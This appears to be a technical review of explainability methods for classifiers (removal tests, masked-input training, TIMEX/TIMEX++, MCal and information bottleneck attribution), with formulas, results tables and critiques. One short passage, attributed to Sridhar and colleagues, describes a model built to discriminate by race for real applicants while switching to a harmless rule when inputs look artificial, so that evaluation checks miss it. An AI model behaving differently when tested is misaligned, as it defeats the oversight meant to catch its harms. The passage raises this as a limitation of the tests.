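Later work raises further doubts about the rankings. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR, so a method's score may partly depend on how smooth its maps are. This could help explain the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels. The same paper finds the bias in ROAD, an alternative that avoids most of the computation needed for retraining.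 According to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, ROAD's developers had found that ROAR ranked methods differently depending on whether it removed the most or the least relevant pixels first.

### Training the model to expect missing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to unusual inputs for a different reason. They imagine a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, an explainer replaces it with a mask token and checks how much the output changes. The mask token never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings. Suppose the model gives "good" a 90% probability of being positive. If one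 training run gives the mask token 20%, "good" looks very important, but if another gives it 95%, "good" seems to count slightly against the prediction.

People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues, borrowing a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, call an explanation "socially misaligned" when it conveys something else.

They compared five ways of removing words, using ten training runs each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and classified the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they used a mask token or blocked the model's attention to the missing words. Replacing words with zero vectors was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Filling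 the gaps with words from a generative model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the inputs are to the model. This proxy is doubtful when a generator fills in the masked words, because a plausible new word can also be misleading evidence. For example, a generator that fills "the film was ___" with "dull" produces an ordinary sentence with the wrong sentiment.

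Their remedy is to train the model on masked inputs as well. To each training batch, they add a copy of every input that keeps its label but only a random 5% to 50% of its words. Because the masks are random, as in REAL-X, the model cannot learn to infer the label from which words are masked. This training improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between fills. Accuracy on ordinary test inputs fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

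Hase and colleagues also found signs that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a subset of words that pushes a model's confidence to an extreme. For each SNLI example, they tried random masks and kept whichever left the model most confident in its original prediction. With ordinary models, the best masks raised confidence 1.5 points above its level on the full text, even though they kept at most half the words. With the specially trained models, the best masks lowered confidence by 15.4 points. The other datasets showed no comparable difference between the two kinds of model on this test. But when the search looked for words whose removal would lower confidence, the drops were larger with ordinary models on every dataset, by up to 24 points.

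This remedy has to be applied during training, so using it to explain a model already in use means first replacing that model.

### The fine-tuned copy in TIMEX

Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, leave the original model unchanged and train a copy to handle masked inputs. Their explainer, TIMEX, treats the classifier as two parts: an encoder, which turns a time series into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor, which turns the embedding into a label. One network chooses the mask. TIMEX blocks attention to the masked values where the architecture allows it and replaces them with Gaussian noise where it does not. It then trains a copy of the encoder, starting from the original's weights, to process the masked series.

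To keep the copy close to the original, TIMEX compares pairs of inputs. If the original encoder places two heartbeats close together, the copy should place their masked versions close together too. The loss is the average over all pairs of

(D(zᵢ, zⱼ) − Dᴱ(zᵢᴱ, zⱼᴱ))²

where z is an embedding from the original encoder, zᴱ is one from the copy, and D and Dᴱ measure the similarity between two embeddings. A second loss does the same for the output probabilities. Because this second loss also compares only pairs, a copy that swapped the two labels in a binary task throughout would satisfy it perfectly.

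On the ECG dataset, masks made using both losses scored 0.47 for matching the QRS intervals, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.37 for the output loss alone and 0.16 for the embedding loss alone. These scores support matching both the embeddings and the outputs, though they measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

Besides the risk that the copy learns to read signals, Liu and colleagues object that TIMEX needs the classifier's architecture and weights to make the copy, but many classifiers are available only as black boxes. They add that a copy can behave consistently with the original and still have a different explanation.

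The signalling objection identifies a risk but does not establish how far TIMEX suffers from it. To match the distances between embeddings, a code would have to carry more information than the label. There is also some evidence against pure signalling. Queen and colleagues removed the features that TIMEX ranked lowest and passed the rest to the original model, which cannot read the copy's codes. On three real-world datasets, the original model's predictions were better than after random removal. But this check relies on the original model's outputs for masked inputs, and TIMEX was designed to avoid relying on them.

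### Correcting the outputs afterwards

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the input and the model unchanged and correct the model's outputs. If z is the list of raw scores that the model gives to the classes, their method, MCal, replaces it with

Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b is a list of adjustments. They fit both so that the corrected output on a randomly masked input predicts the model's own label for the full input. A two-class model needs only six numbers. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing features, because the distortion grows as more features disappear.

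They measure the distortion by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs with how often it does so on complete ones:

KL(class frequencies, masked ‖ class frequencies, complete)

On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the distortion more than retraining or redesigning the model did, without lowering accuracy. Changing the fill had inconsistent effects. Some models have built-in support for missing values, but on two tabular datasets that support made the distortion worse.

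Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs. Their measure only partly supports this. If 70% of complete scans are healthy, a sensible model given a blank scan should always guess "healthy", but the measure would count this as 0.51 bits of distortion. It would also miss errors that cancel out, such as ten tumours labelled healthy and ten healthy scans labelled as tumours. If a fill makes two different scans produce the same scores, correcting those scores cannot separate them.

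MCal also improved the measured quality of LIME and SHAP explanations on brain scans. The test measured whether the model stayed confident when it received only the top-ranked features. But MCal trains the model's outputs for masked inputs to match its original prediction, which would tend to raise that confidence whichever features remained.

### When an unusual input is fair evidence

Hase and colleagues also give the best argument for removal tests. If someone changes part of an input and a fixed model becomes less confident, the change certainly caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the masked input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

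Hooker and colleagues generated test examples with 16 features, only four of which contained the signal that determined the label. All 16 shared a source of noise that was generally much stronger than the signal. They then deliberately ranked the 12 signal-free features as most important. Without retraining, removing those 12 features quickly reduced accuracy, even though they contained no signal. With retraining, accuracy held up until the four signal features began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues take this as a success for ROAR, their retraining method.

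Yet a model can make good use of a feature that contains only noise. Suppose the first feature is signal plus noise, the second is the same noise, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second feature doesn't predict the label by itself, but replacing it with its average leaves the noise in and causes errors. The linear model in their experiment would generally use the 12 features in this way. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that this model depended on them, whereas ROAR tested whether a new model could manage without them.

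Some masked inputs resemble real ones. If an electrode records a flat line when it comes off, filling its channel with zeros shows how the classifier would behave in that case. A model trained with random masking has also learned a response to missing features.

The output on a masked input can also depend on how the model responds to the fill alone. If a model outputs "normal" for a trace made entirely of fill, then "normal" for a masked trace is weak evidence that the kept features mattered. "Abnormal" would be stronger evidence, particularly if the output is the same under several fills with different artefacts. Comparing a mask with random masks of the same size controls for the amount of fill but not for its shape, since a solid block and scattered points create different edges.

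None of these checks works against a model built to evade them. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit the gap between real and masked inputs to hide a model's use of race or gender. Such a model could base its decisions on race for real applicants and switch to a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. Removal tests would then detect only the harmless rule.

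## Limiting information with noise inside the network

Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), which Schulz and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds noise between two layers of the network, so no part of the input has to be filled in. The more noise it adds, the less information the later layers receive. IBA searches for a pattern of noise that blocks as much information as possible while the network still gives the right label, and then maps where the remaining information gets through.

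### From activations to a map

IBA starts with a trained image classifier and never changes its weights. Each layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, filled with numbers called activations. A position in the grid corresponds roughly to a place in the image, but less so in later layers, so Schulz and colleagues use the end of the third of ResNet-50's five stages. They run a set of images through the network to estimate the mean μ and variance σ² of each activation there.

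For the image they want to explain, they replace every activation R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². When λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged. When λ is 0, the later layers receive only noise of a typical size for that activation.

Each activation has its own λ, and gradient descent adjusts them all to minimise

cross-entropy + β × information cost

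The cross-entropy is low when the network gives the target label a high probability. The search starts with every λ at about 0.993, so almost everything gets through, and takes ten steps. Each step uses ten copies of the image with different noise, so each map requires 100 runs of the network. The search also blurs the λ values slightly. Without the blur, they form a grid pattern because some later layers skip positions.

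To draw the map, Schulz and colleagues calculate how much information each activation retains, sum it across channels at each position, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. In one photograph of monkeys, the map assigns up to 3 bits per pixel to the faces and close to zero to a tree.

The per-sample version searches for λ separately for each image. In the readout version, a small network learns from the whole training set to predict λ from the classifier's activations at several depths, so it can produce a map for a new image without a search. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-sample version, which scored better in their tests.

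The two versions also differ in what they know. The per-sample search receives the correct label as its target, whereas the readout network has to choose λ without it. This has a large effect on ResNet-50's accuracy once the bottleneck is in place (k is the number of activations in the layer):

| β | Accuracy, per-sample | Accuracy, readout |
|---|---|---|
| no bottleneck | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.1/k | 96.3% | 75.6% |
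| 1/k | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 42.7% | 30.2% |

The per-sample search can raise accuracy to 100% because it suppresses activations that favour other labels. For the 24% of images that ResNet-50 originally misclassified, the map therefore explains an answer the network did not give. Using the network's own output as the target would fix that mismatch, but the search could still exaggerate the network's confidence by removing evidence for other labels.

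### The price of one activation

The information cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) bound on the compactness term, with a Gaussian as the prior. It is easiest to calculate after standardising the activation:

r = (R − μ) / σ

An r of 2 means that the activation is two standard deviations above its average. In these units, the noisy activation for a given image is Gaussian with mean λr and standard deviation 1 − λ. The prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is what the later layers would receive if λ were 0. The divergence of a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s from that prior is

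−ln s + (s² + m²)/2 − 1/2

Substituting m = λr and s = 1 − λ gives the cost of one activation:

−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²r²)/2 − 1/2

The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

| λ | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 0.64 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 3.19 bits | 4.94 bits |
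| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

When λ is 0.5, an activation at exactly its average value still adds 0.46 bits, because there is less noise and the value can be identified as near the average. An unusual activation adds more at the same λ. If the search left every λ at 0.5, the map would still be brighter wherever the activations were unusual, whether or not they affected the label.

The formula also overestimates the information. Even for an activation that follows the Gaussian, it gives an average of 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5, when the true mutual information is 0.5 bits. The gap grows when activations duplicate each other, because the formula counts each one separately. For two activations that always have the same value, it gives 1.28 bits in total, although their noisy versions carry only 0.79 bits. Neighbouring activations in an image classifier often carry overlapping information.

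Schulz and colleagues argue that measuring information in bits is an advantage because it should allow comparisons between models and between images. But the amounts of information they report do not match the formula. At the starting value of λ, the formula gives an average of 5 nats per activation and a minimum of 4.5, whereas they report 2.5 for ResNet-50. A constant error would not change the ranking of regions, but it would undermine comparisons of absolute amounts.

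### What a score near zero supports

Schulz and colleagues say IBA guarantees that regions scored close to zero are unnecessary for the network's decision. The argument relies on IBA's information term being an upper bound on the information passed to later layers. If this bound is zero for a group of activations, the later layers received only noise from them. If the network still gave the target label, it can produce that label without those activations.

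That reasoning holds for a score of exactly zero if the network still gives the label. At β = 100/k, the per-sample version gets the label wrong on more than half the images, and for those images a low score is not evidence that the region was unnecessary.

Scores close to zero are weaker evidence for the claim, because small amounts add up. A tenth of a 224 × 224 image is about 5,000 pixels. At 0.01 bits each, those pixels could carry 50 bits in total, and identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes at most 10. The region would look empty on the map but could still contain enough information to determine the label. The scores are a loose upper bound, so the true amount may be far smaller, but this can't be confirmed from the scores alone. Setting λ to 0 throughout the region and running the network again would be a direct check.

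The network may normally use a region even if the region is unnecessary for the prediction. If a photograph contains two dogs, either could be enough for the label "dog", so the search can save bits by blocking one of them, even though the unmodified network may have relied on both. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the search may discard evidence when an image contains several copies of an object, and that the network might use a zero-scored area when there is no noise.

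The guarantee also applies to activations rather than pixels. Each activation in the chosen layer of ResNet-50 depends on a patch of the image up to 91 pixels wide, although neighbouring positions on the grid are only 8 pixels apart. In the monkey photograph, activations centred on a face can therefore include information from the tree beside it. The evidence supports the claim that the network does not need the activations centred on the tree, but Schulz and colleagues make the stronger claim that it does not need the tree itself.

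High scores have no comparable guarantee. An upper bound can be high even when little information gets through, and the later layers may not use all of what does. The search should close any activation that the prediction doesn't depend on, since the objective penalises the information an open activation lets through. But the search stops after ten steps, and because of the blur, opening one activation partly opens its neighbours.

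### Why matched noise still disturbs the network

Noise with the same mean and variance as the layer's activations disturbs the network less than a black patch does, because each noisy activation stays within a plausible range and there are no sharp mask edges. However, mixing the noise with the activations can still reduce the variance. At λ = 0.5, the mixture contains half the activation and half the noise, so its variance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 times the original. Keeping the variance constant would require a weight of √(1 − λ²) on the noise, or 0.87 instead of 0.5.

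Schulz and colleagues point out another mismatch, which arises because λ depends on the image. If the search tends to set λ high when an activation is high and low when the activation is low, the average of what gets through rises above μ.

IBA draws the noise for each activation independently, so even perfect means and variances would not preserve the relationships between neighbouring values or between channels that respond to related patterns. Noise fills in the input also break the relationships between neighbouring values. The layer in ResNet-50 has about 400,000 activations, each with its own λ, so the search has a lot of freedom to find combinations that favour the target label.

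### The evaluation in 2020

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, using three measures. They reported that IBA performed best in five of six settings.

Four of those settings used image degradation, which divides each image into tiles and replaces them one by one, either from the highest score to the lowest or in reverse. With a good map, the network's confidence should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the metric was the area between the two confidence curves. With 14 × 14 tiles on ResNet-50, an older method, Guided Grad-CAM, scored 0.577 and the best per-sample version of IBA scored 0.573. IBA scored highest in the other three settings, by 0.008 to 0.027.

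The margins were much larger in the remaining two settings, which tested whether the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box drawn around the object. On ResNet-50, the per-sample version placed 62.0% of the top pixels inside the box, compared with 46.8% for Guided Grad-CAM and 16.7% for random scores.

For the third measure, they hid random groups of tiles and checked whether the total score of the hidden tiles predicted the fall in the network's output. The per-sample version had the highest correlation on both networks when they hid more than 2% of the pixels.

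The close results on degradation are weak evidence for IBA, because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings on that measure, while the baselines used the settings their developers suggested. The box test has a clearer winner, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Later independent comparisons are a better guide to how IBA performs against newer methods.

### Carrying the bottleneck back to the input

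An early layer gives more precise locations, but its neighbouring values are highly redundant, so the formula for estimating information overestimates it more severely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed this effect in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. As they moved IBA towards the first layer of VGG-16, the broom in a photograph faded from the map and the scores spread almost evenly across the image.

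InputIBA uses a deep layer to guide a mask on the pixels. It first runs ordinary IBA on that layer, then looks for a noisy version of the input that reproduces the resulting distribution of activations. A generator learns the input mask and the noise, while a second network is trained to distinguish the generator's activations from IBA's. Finally, InputIBA searches for another pixel mask, Λ, using the noisy input from the previous step as the prior.

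This changes the price of each pixel. If λ_G is the mask value that the generator found for a pixel, and r is again the standardised value, the cost is

ln[(1 − λ_GΛ)/(1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + r²Λ²(1 − λ_G)²] / [2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] − 1/2

When λ_G is 0, the information penalty is the same as before. For Λ = 0.5 and r = 2, that is 1.18 bits. The penalty falls to 0.50 bits when λ_G is 0.5, and to 0 bits when λ_G is 1. Keeping pixels that matter to the deep layer therefore adds little to the penalty.

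The drawback is that the penalty no longer bounds the information in the input, because the bound requires a prior that is the same for every image and this one contains part of the image being explained. A pixel can pass almost unchanged with no penalty. InputIBA uses the mask Λ itself as the map, so a zero still means that the network received only noise for that pixel, but the values don't measure information in bits. Adding noise to the pixels also brings back the problem of out-of-distribution inputs.

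Zhang and colleagues tested localization by measuring how much of the attribution fell inside the object's bounding box at a range of thresholds. InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA scored 0.356, and the best competing methods scored 0.421. InputIBA also did best on ImageNet when they added or removed pixels in order of importance. On ROAR, which they ran with smaller images, it came slightly behind Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps. Blurring InputIBA's maps closed the gap, which is consistent with reports that ROAR favors blurry maps. Each InputIBA map took 24 seconds to compute on VGG-16.

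InputIBA has a clearer advantage on text. Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to a recurrent network, which reads a film review one word at a time. The network's hidden values at each word also contain information about earlier words, so a word's score may reflect those earlier words instead. In an example review, IBA highlighted almost every word, while InputIBA highlighted a few relevant ones.

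### Bottlenecks in transformers

Transformers create a similar difficulty because their attention layers repeatedly mix information between words or image patches. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) describes the first use of IBA on these models. IBA outperformed Integrated Gradients and LIME on four language datasets.

CoIBA, a newer version for images, restricts information in several layers at once, so the map does not depend on the choice of a single layer. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025) places bottlenecks just before the attention step in layers 4 to 12 of a standard-sized model. Vision transformers have connections that carry each patch's values around the attention step. If the noise affects only the attention branch, a zero score means no information from a patch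 reached other patches at that step, but the patch's own values could still continue through the network.

CoIBA beat IBA and four other methods on 13 combinations of model and dataset, in tests that added the most important pixels first and in tests that deleted them first. It took almost the same time per map as IBA (0.062 seconds compared with 0.060). The results for location were mixed. CoIBA did worse than IBA on one standard model, ViT-B (0.248 compared with 0.297), but better on another, DeiT-B (0.269 compared with 0.235).

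A test with artificial birds shows more clearly what the extra bottlenecks improve. Because the birds have known parts, researchers can cleanly remove a beak or a wing and check whether the explanation reflects the change. IBA scored higher than CoIBA on all four tests of whether the explanation included the important parts. CoIBA scored higher than IBA overall (89.8 vs. 80.8), mainly because it was much better at matching parts to the right class when a bird combined parts from several classes (98.2 vs. 71.7).

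The supplement also reports how β affects accuracy with the bottlenecks in place, with separate figures for images that the model originally classified correctly and incorrectly:

| β | ViT-B, originally right | ViT-B, originally wrong | DeiT-B, originally right | DeiT-B, originally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 86.6% | 100.0% | 90.1% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 90.2% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 88.8% | 99.8% | 94.5% |
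| 10 | 15.2% | 13.4% | 36.6% | 43.3% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The fall between β = 1 and β = 10 appears in a discussion of out-of-distribution inputs and excessive compression. The chosen β is 1 in that discussion but 10 in the list of settings, and at 10 ViT-B gets most of the images wrong. Another concern is that, with β at 1 or below, the bottlenecks turn 87% to 95% of the models' mistakes into correct answers. As with ResNet-50, the maps for those images explain answers that the models did not originally give.

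### Explaining a match between an image and a caption

Models such as CLIP turn an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measure how closely the lists match. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) introduced M2IB, a version of the bottleneck that preserves this match because there is no class label to preserve. To explain the image, M2IB adds noise to the image's activations while keeping the result close to the caption. It explains the caption the same way, by adding noise to the text's activations while keeping the result close to the image. The method works for any model that places different kinds of data in a shared space, and the paper includes examples with six kinds.

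In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object that M2IB's maps vary between runs and depend on β. They add that the amount of information in bits is never negative, so the map cannot show evidence against a match. In one of their examples, M2IB highlights a cat's face even though the text refers to a dog.

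Their alternative, NIB, uses one λ for the whole layer and shrinks the noise to zero. If z is the list of activations and S is the match with the caption, activation i gets the score

∫₀¹ zᵢ × S'ᵢ(λz) dλ

where S'ᵢ is the rate at which the match changes as that activation changes. The scores can be negative, they are the same on every run, and together they add up to the difference between the match with the layer intact and the match with the layer at zero.

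This is the formula for Integrated Gradients, applied to a hidden layer with zeros as the baseline. It keeps little of the bottleneck, because without noise, multiplying the activations by any λ above zero removes no information. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the results recovers the original values. Zhu and colleagues argue that a smaller λ transmits less information, but this is true only when there is a fixed amount of noise. β disappears because the method no longer trades informativeness against compactness. The scores also depend on the model's response to activations that are all close to zero, which may be as unlike the model's usual activations as noisy ones are.

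NIB may still produce useful maps. On three datasets, Zhu and colleagues kept only the features that a map ranked highly and measured how much the match got worse. With image features from ImageNet, the drop was 0.90 for NIB and 1.16 for M2IB. With text features from a collection of web captions, it was 0.27 for NIB and 1.71 for M2IB. NIB was also two to three times as fast. Two older methods beat NIB on some measures of how often the match improved.

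A computer approximates the integral by adding up steps, so more steps should give a more accurate answer. With text, however, more steps made the maps worse as measured by the drop, which casts doubt on the text results. Going from 5 steps to 20 increased the drop from 0.21 to 0.47 on web captions and from 0.38 to 0.83 on another dataset, Flickr8k. The results also varied by layer. On ImageNet, layer 3 gave better results than layer 9 for images but far worse results for text.

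### When the caption does not match

Many image–caption pairs collected from the web match only partly. M2IB still looks for features that connect them, so it can produce a confident map for a caption that has little to do with the image. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call this a forced explanation. Their method learns an extra number for each pair, σ(x)², which represents how uncertain the match is. When this number is high, the search puts less pressure on the mask to preserve the match, and the activations it blocks receive stronger noise:

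Z = λR + σ(x)(1 − λ)ε

The test of TIB used photographs with known object outlines, with accurate captions and two kinds of deliberately mismatched ones. The score was the overlap between the map and the outline, as a percentage of the total area covered by either one.

| Caption | M2IB | NIB | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.3% |
| selective bias | 11.8% | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| perturbation bias | 8.7% | 7.1% | 11.8% |

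TIB had the highest overlap for each kind of caption, although all the overlaps were small. On real captions, it usually did better than M2IB and NIB. One exception was the drop on text features from web captions, which was smaller for M2IB (0.90) than for TIB (1.10).

The uncertainty estimate could simply reflect how hard a caption is to match. To test this, Huang, Liu and Jiao had a language model rewrite accurate captions in vaguer terms, so that "A busy bus station" became a longer description of a transit hub. When they ran the search for longer, the estimated uncertainty fell considerably for these captions but stayed high for captions with deliberate errors.

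Varying the noise with the input weakens the guarantee about zero scores. If every λ is 0, the later layers receive only σ(x)ε. They can estimate σ(x) from the spread of those values, so they still get some information about the input. Huang, Liu and Jiao acknowledge that information can leak this way and that the theory behind NIB then holds only approximately.

TIB's weaker maps for mismatched captions are appropriate when the model gives the image and caption a low similarity score, but a wrong caption doesn't always score low. For example, CLIP might give a photograph of a dog on a sofa a moderate match with "a cat on a sofa". An explanation of that score should highlight the sofa, and perhaps the parts of the dog that CLIP matched with "cat". If TIB reduces the attribution because the caption is wrong, it may hide the reason for the model's mistake.

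### Training a classifier that is easier to explain

All the methods so far try to explain a model that has already been trained. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* (Shu, 2025) instead changes how the classifier is trained, without changing the explainer. During training, the method measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to each pixel and uses the result to divide the image into a foreground and a background. It then penalises variation in sensitivity across the background and encourages similar-looking images to have similar patterns of sensitivity in the foreground. Despite its name, the method has no noisy bottleneck, and Shu says that it does not estimate the quantities in the classical objective.

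Shu trained matched pairs of classifiers, with and without the method, on five datasets and four types of network. Accuracy was higher with the method in all 20 comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points. On the three datasets with detailed categories, such as bird species, adding pixels in order of importance raised the model's confidence faster in all 12 comparisons. Deleting pixels in the same order gave worse results in 9 of the 12. Training took about 2.4 times as long with the method. Some comparisons had no repeated runs, so part of the difference could be chance.

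A control experiment with ResNet-50 on bird photographs suggests that the choice of foreground matters. The average score for adding pixels was 48.5 for the ordinary classifier, 51.7 with a random foreground and 59.2 with the full method. As with training on masked inputs, these gains apply only to the new classifier.

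## Learning a mask with a price on each kept feature

In TIMEX++, Liu and colleagues train one network to produce the masks for all inputs. For each feature, the network outputs a probability π, and the mask keeps the feature (1) with probability π and otherwise drops it (0). After training, explaining an input takes only one pass through the network. TIMEX++ took 0.16 seconds to explain the test data in PAM, a set of human-activity recordings. Dynamask, which optimizes a new mask for each input, took 105 seconds.

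The compactness term compares each π with a fixed rate r, the prior keep-rate, which is the same for every input.

### What the penalty charges for

The cost of one feature is the KL divergence between a coin with probability π and a coin with probability r:

π ln(π/r) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − r))

| π | Cost at r = 0.5 | Cost at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always drop) | 0.69 nats | 0.11 nats |
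| 0.1 | 0.37 nats | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 nats |
| 0.9 | 0.37 nats | 1.76 nats |
| 1 (always keep) | 0.69 nats | 2.30 nats |

At r = 0.5, the penalty is the same whether a feature is certain to be kept or certain to be dropped, and it is zero when the feature is kept with probability 0.5. The penalty therefore favors probabilities near 0.5 and does not favor small masks. At r = 0.1, the penalty for certainly keeping a feature is about 22 times the penalty for certainly dropping it, so small masks have a lower penalty.

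Rearranging the formula separates the two effects:

cost = π ln((1 − r)/r) − H(π) − ln(1 − r)

The first part is a penalty for keeping the feature, which is 2.20 nats at r = 0.1, zero at r = 0.5 and negative for larger r. The second part subtracts the entropy of the coin, so uncertainty lowers the total penalty at every r.

In the majority example, with its three features and two corners, every hard mask has a penalty of 3.47 nats at r = 0.5, however many of the five pixels it keeps. At r = 0.1, the penalty is 0.53 nats for an empty mask, 2.72 for a mask that keeps a single corner, and 7.12 for one that keeps the three features. The lower rate penalizes larger masks more, but it also gives the corner signal a smaller penalty than the features that decided the vote.

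The penalty, averaged over inputs, is an upper bound on I(X;M), the information that the mask itself gives about the input, which is different from the information in the kept values. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, point out that a mask of all ones is independent of the input but keeps all of it. They avoid this by setting r below 0.5.

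Their derivation does include a term for the content of the kept sentences, which they write as r times the entropy of the input and leave out because it is constant. But if the prior draws kept sentences from the data, the multiplier should be the explainer's own π, and the term is not constant. It would penalize an unusual sentence more than a common one. Without it, every sentence gets the same penalty, whatever its content. Leaving out the term departs from mutual information, but it also avoids the infinite penalty that I(X;X') puts on an exact real number.

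### Training through a coin flip

Sampling a mask creates a difficulty for gradient descent. Raising π from 0.60 to 0.61 usually leaves the result of the coin flip unchanged, so the loss gives no slope to follow. Paranjape and colleagues tried REINFORCE, an algorithm that estimates the slope from sampled outcomes, and found it unstable. They switched to a relaxed coin, which lands on a number between 0 and 1. The usual form for a yes-or-no choice is

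m = σ((ln(π/(1 − π)) + g)/τ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, g is random noise and τ is a temperature. With π = 0.6 and g = −0.85, m is 0.39 at τ = 1 and 0.01 at τ = 0.1. Because m changes smoothly with π, ordinary gradient descent works.

Multiplying a feature by 0.01 shrinks it without removing it, so a network trained on such inputs can learn to amplify what remains. A straight-through estimator avoids this problem. It passes exactly 0 or 1 to the model, but ignores the step that converted the mask value to 0 or 1 when calculating the gradient.

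The straight-through gradient is only approximate. Suppose the loss is (m − ½)², which equals 0.25 whether m is 0 or 1. The expected loss then doesn't depend on π, so the true gradient is zero. But the straight-through gradient averages 2π − 1, which pushes π towards one half.

Despite this bias, the estimator helped TIMEX++. Liu and colleagues used AUPRC, for which 1 is perfect, to measure how well the mask values ranked known important features above the rest. The estimator raised AUPRC from 0.78 to 0.89 and from 0.73 to 0.76 on two synthetic datasets, and from 0.62 to 0.66 on ECGs. A separate precision score for the ECGs fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

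### A reversed sign in the TIMEX++ derivation

Liu and colleagues begin with a compactness term that does favour small, hard masks. With β as the price of information and c as a second weight, it is

β Σ H(M) + c |M|

The first part adds up the entropy of each coin, which is zero only when π is 0 or 1. The second part penalizes the number of kept features. To get from this expression to the KL penalty, an appendix fixes the average share of kept features in advance, which makes the second part constant. It then chooses r so that this constant, per feature and divided by β, equals −ln r − ln(1 − r), and equates the whole expression with the KL penalty.

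That last step fails. The paper does not compare the two sides numerically, but they are easy to evaluate for one feature at r = 0.5:

| π | Starting expression, divided by β | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The starting expression is lowest when the explainer is certain, whereas the KL penalty is lowest when the explainer is equally likely to keep or drop a feature, because the entropy has opposite signs in the two. Choosing a different r does not make the two sides of the equation equal, because the left side exceeds the right by 2H(π) − (1 − π) ln r − π ln(1 − r), which is positive for every r between 0 and 1. The KL penalty can still be justified as a bound on I(X;M), but it does not follow from the objective that Liu and colleagues started with.

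Zheng and colleagues extended TIMEX++ to counterfactuals in 2026 and kept the same penalty. They say it enforces "sparsity and determinism" with a sparse prior, but their default r for attribution is 0.5. For counterfactuals they use 0.1, which does lower the penalty on small masks but still rewards uncertainty.

Something else must therefore make the masks hard and small. The straight-through step makes each sampled mask hard, even when π is 0.5 and a feature is equally likely to be kept or dropped. Label consistency has to be the main term that moves π away from 0.5. If dropping a feature changes the model's output, raising π towards 1 improves label consistency, but if the feature makes no difference, only the penalty acts on π and moves it towards 0.5. A sampled mask would then keep the features that matter along with about half of the irrelevant ones.

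The other terms in the loss do not obviously shrink the mask. One discourages jumps between neighbouring probabilities, but it is zero for any uniform mask, including one that keeps everything. Another keeps the generated input close to a noise-padded one. This term should favour larger masks if anything, because the generator can copy kept values but cannot predict random noise.

AUPRC would not reveal a half-full mask, since it depends only on how the mask values rank the features. Liu and colleagues also found that explanation quality was stable for r between 0.4 and 0.7. At r = 0.7, the penalty is 1.20 nats for dropping a feature and 0.36 for keeping it, so it favours large masks. The stable results suggest that the good rankings do not depend on pressure to keep the mask small. Removing the penalty would test this directly, but their ablations remove only four other terms.

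Their advice to raise β for sparser explanations is doubtful for the same reason. At r = 0.5, which they use for every dataset except PAM, a higher β should pull the probabilities closer to 0.5.

The scale of the penalty is also hard to interpret. The printed loss sums the penalty over every entry and sets β to 2, so keeping one feature for certain adds 1.39 nats. The label-consistency loss can never exceed 0.69 nats, so no single feature could lower it enough to offset that increase. If the code instead averages the penalty over the 360 entries of an ECG, keeping a feature for certain adds only 0.004 nats, which a small drop in the label-consistency loss could offset.

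### VIBI and the choice of k

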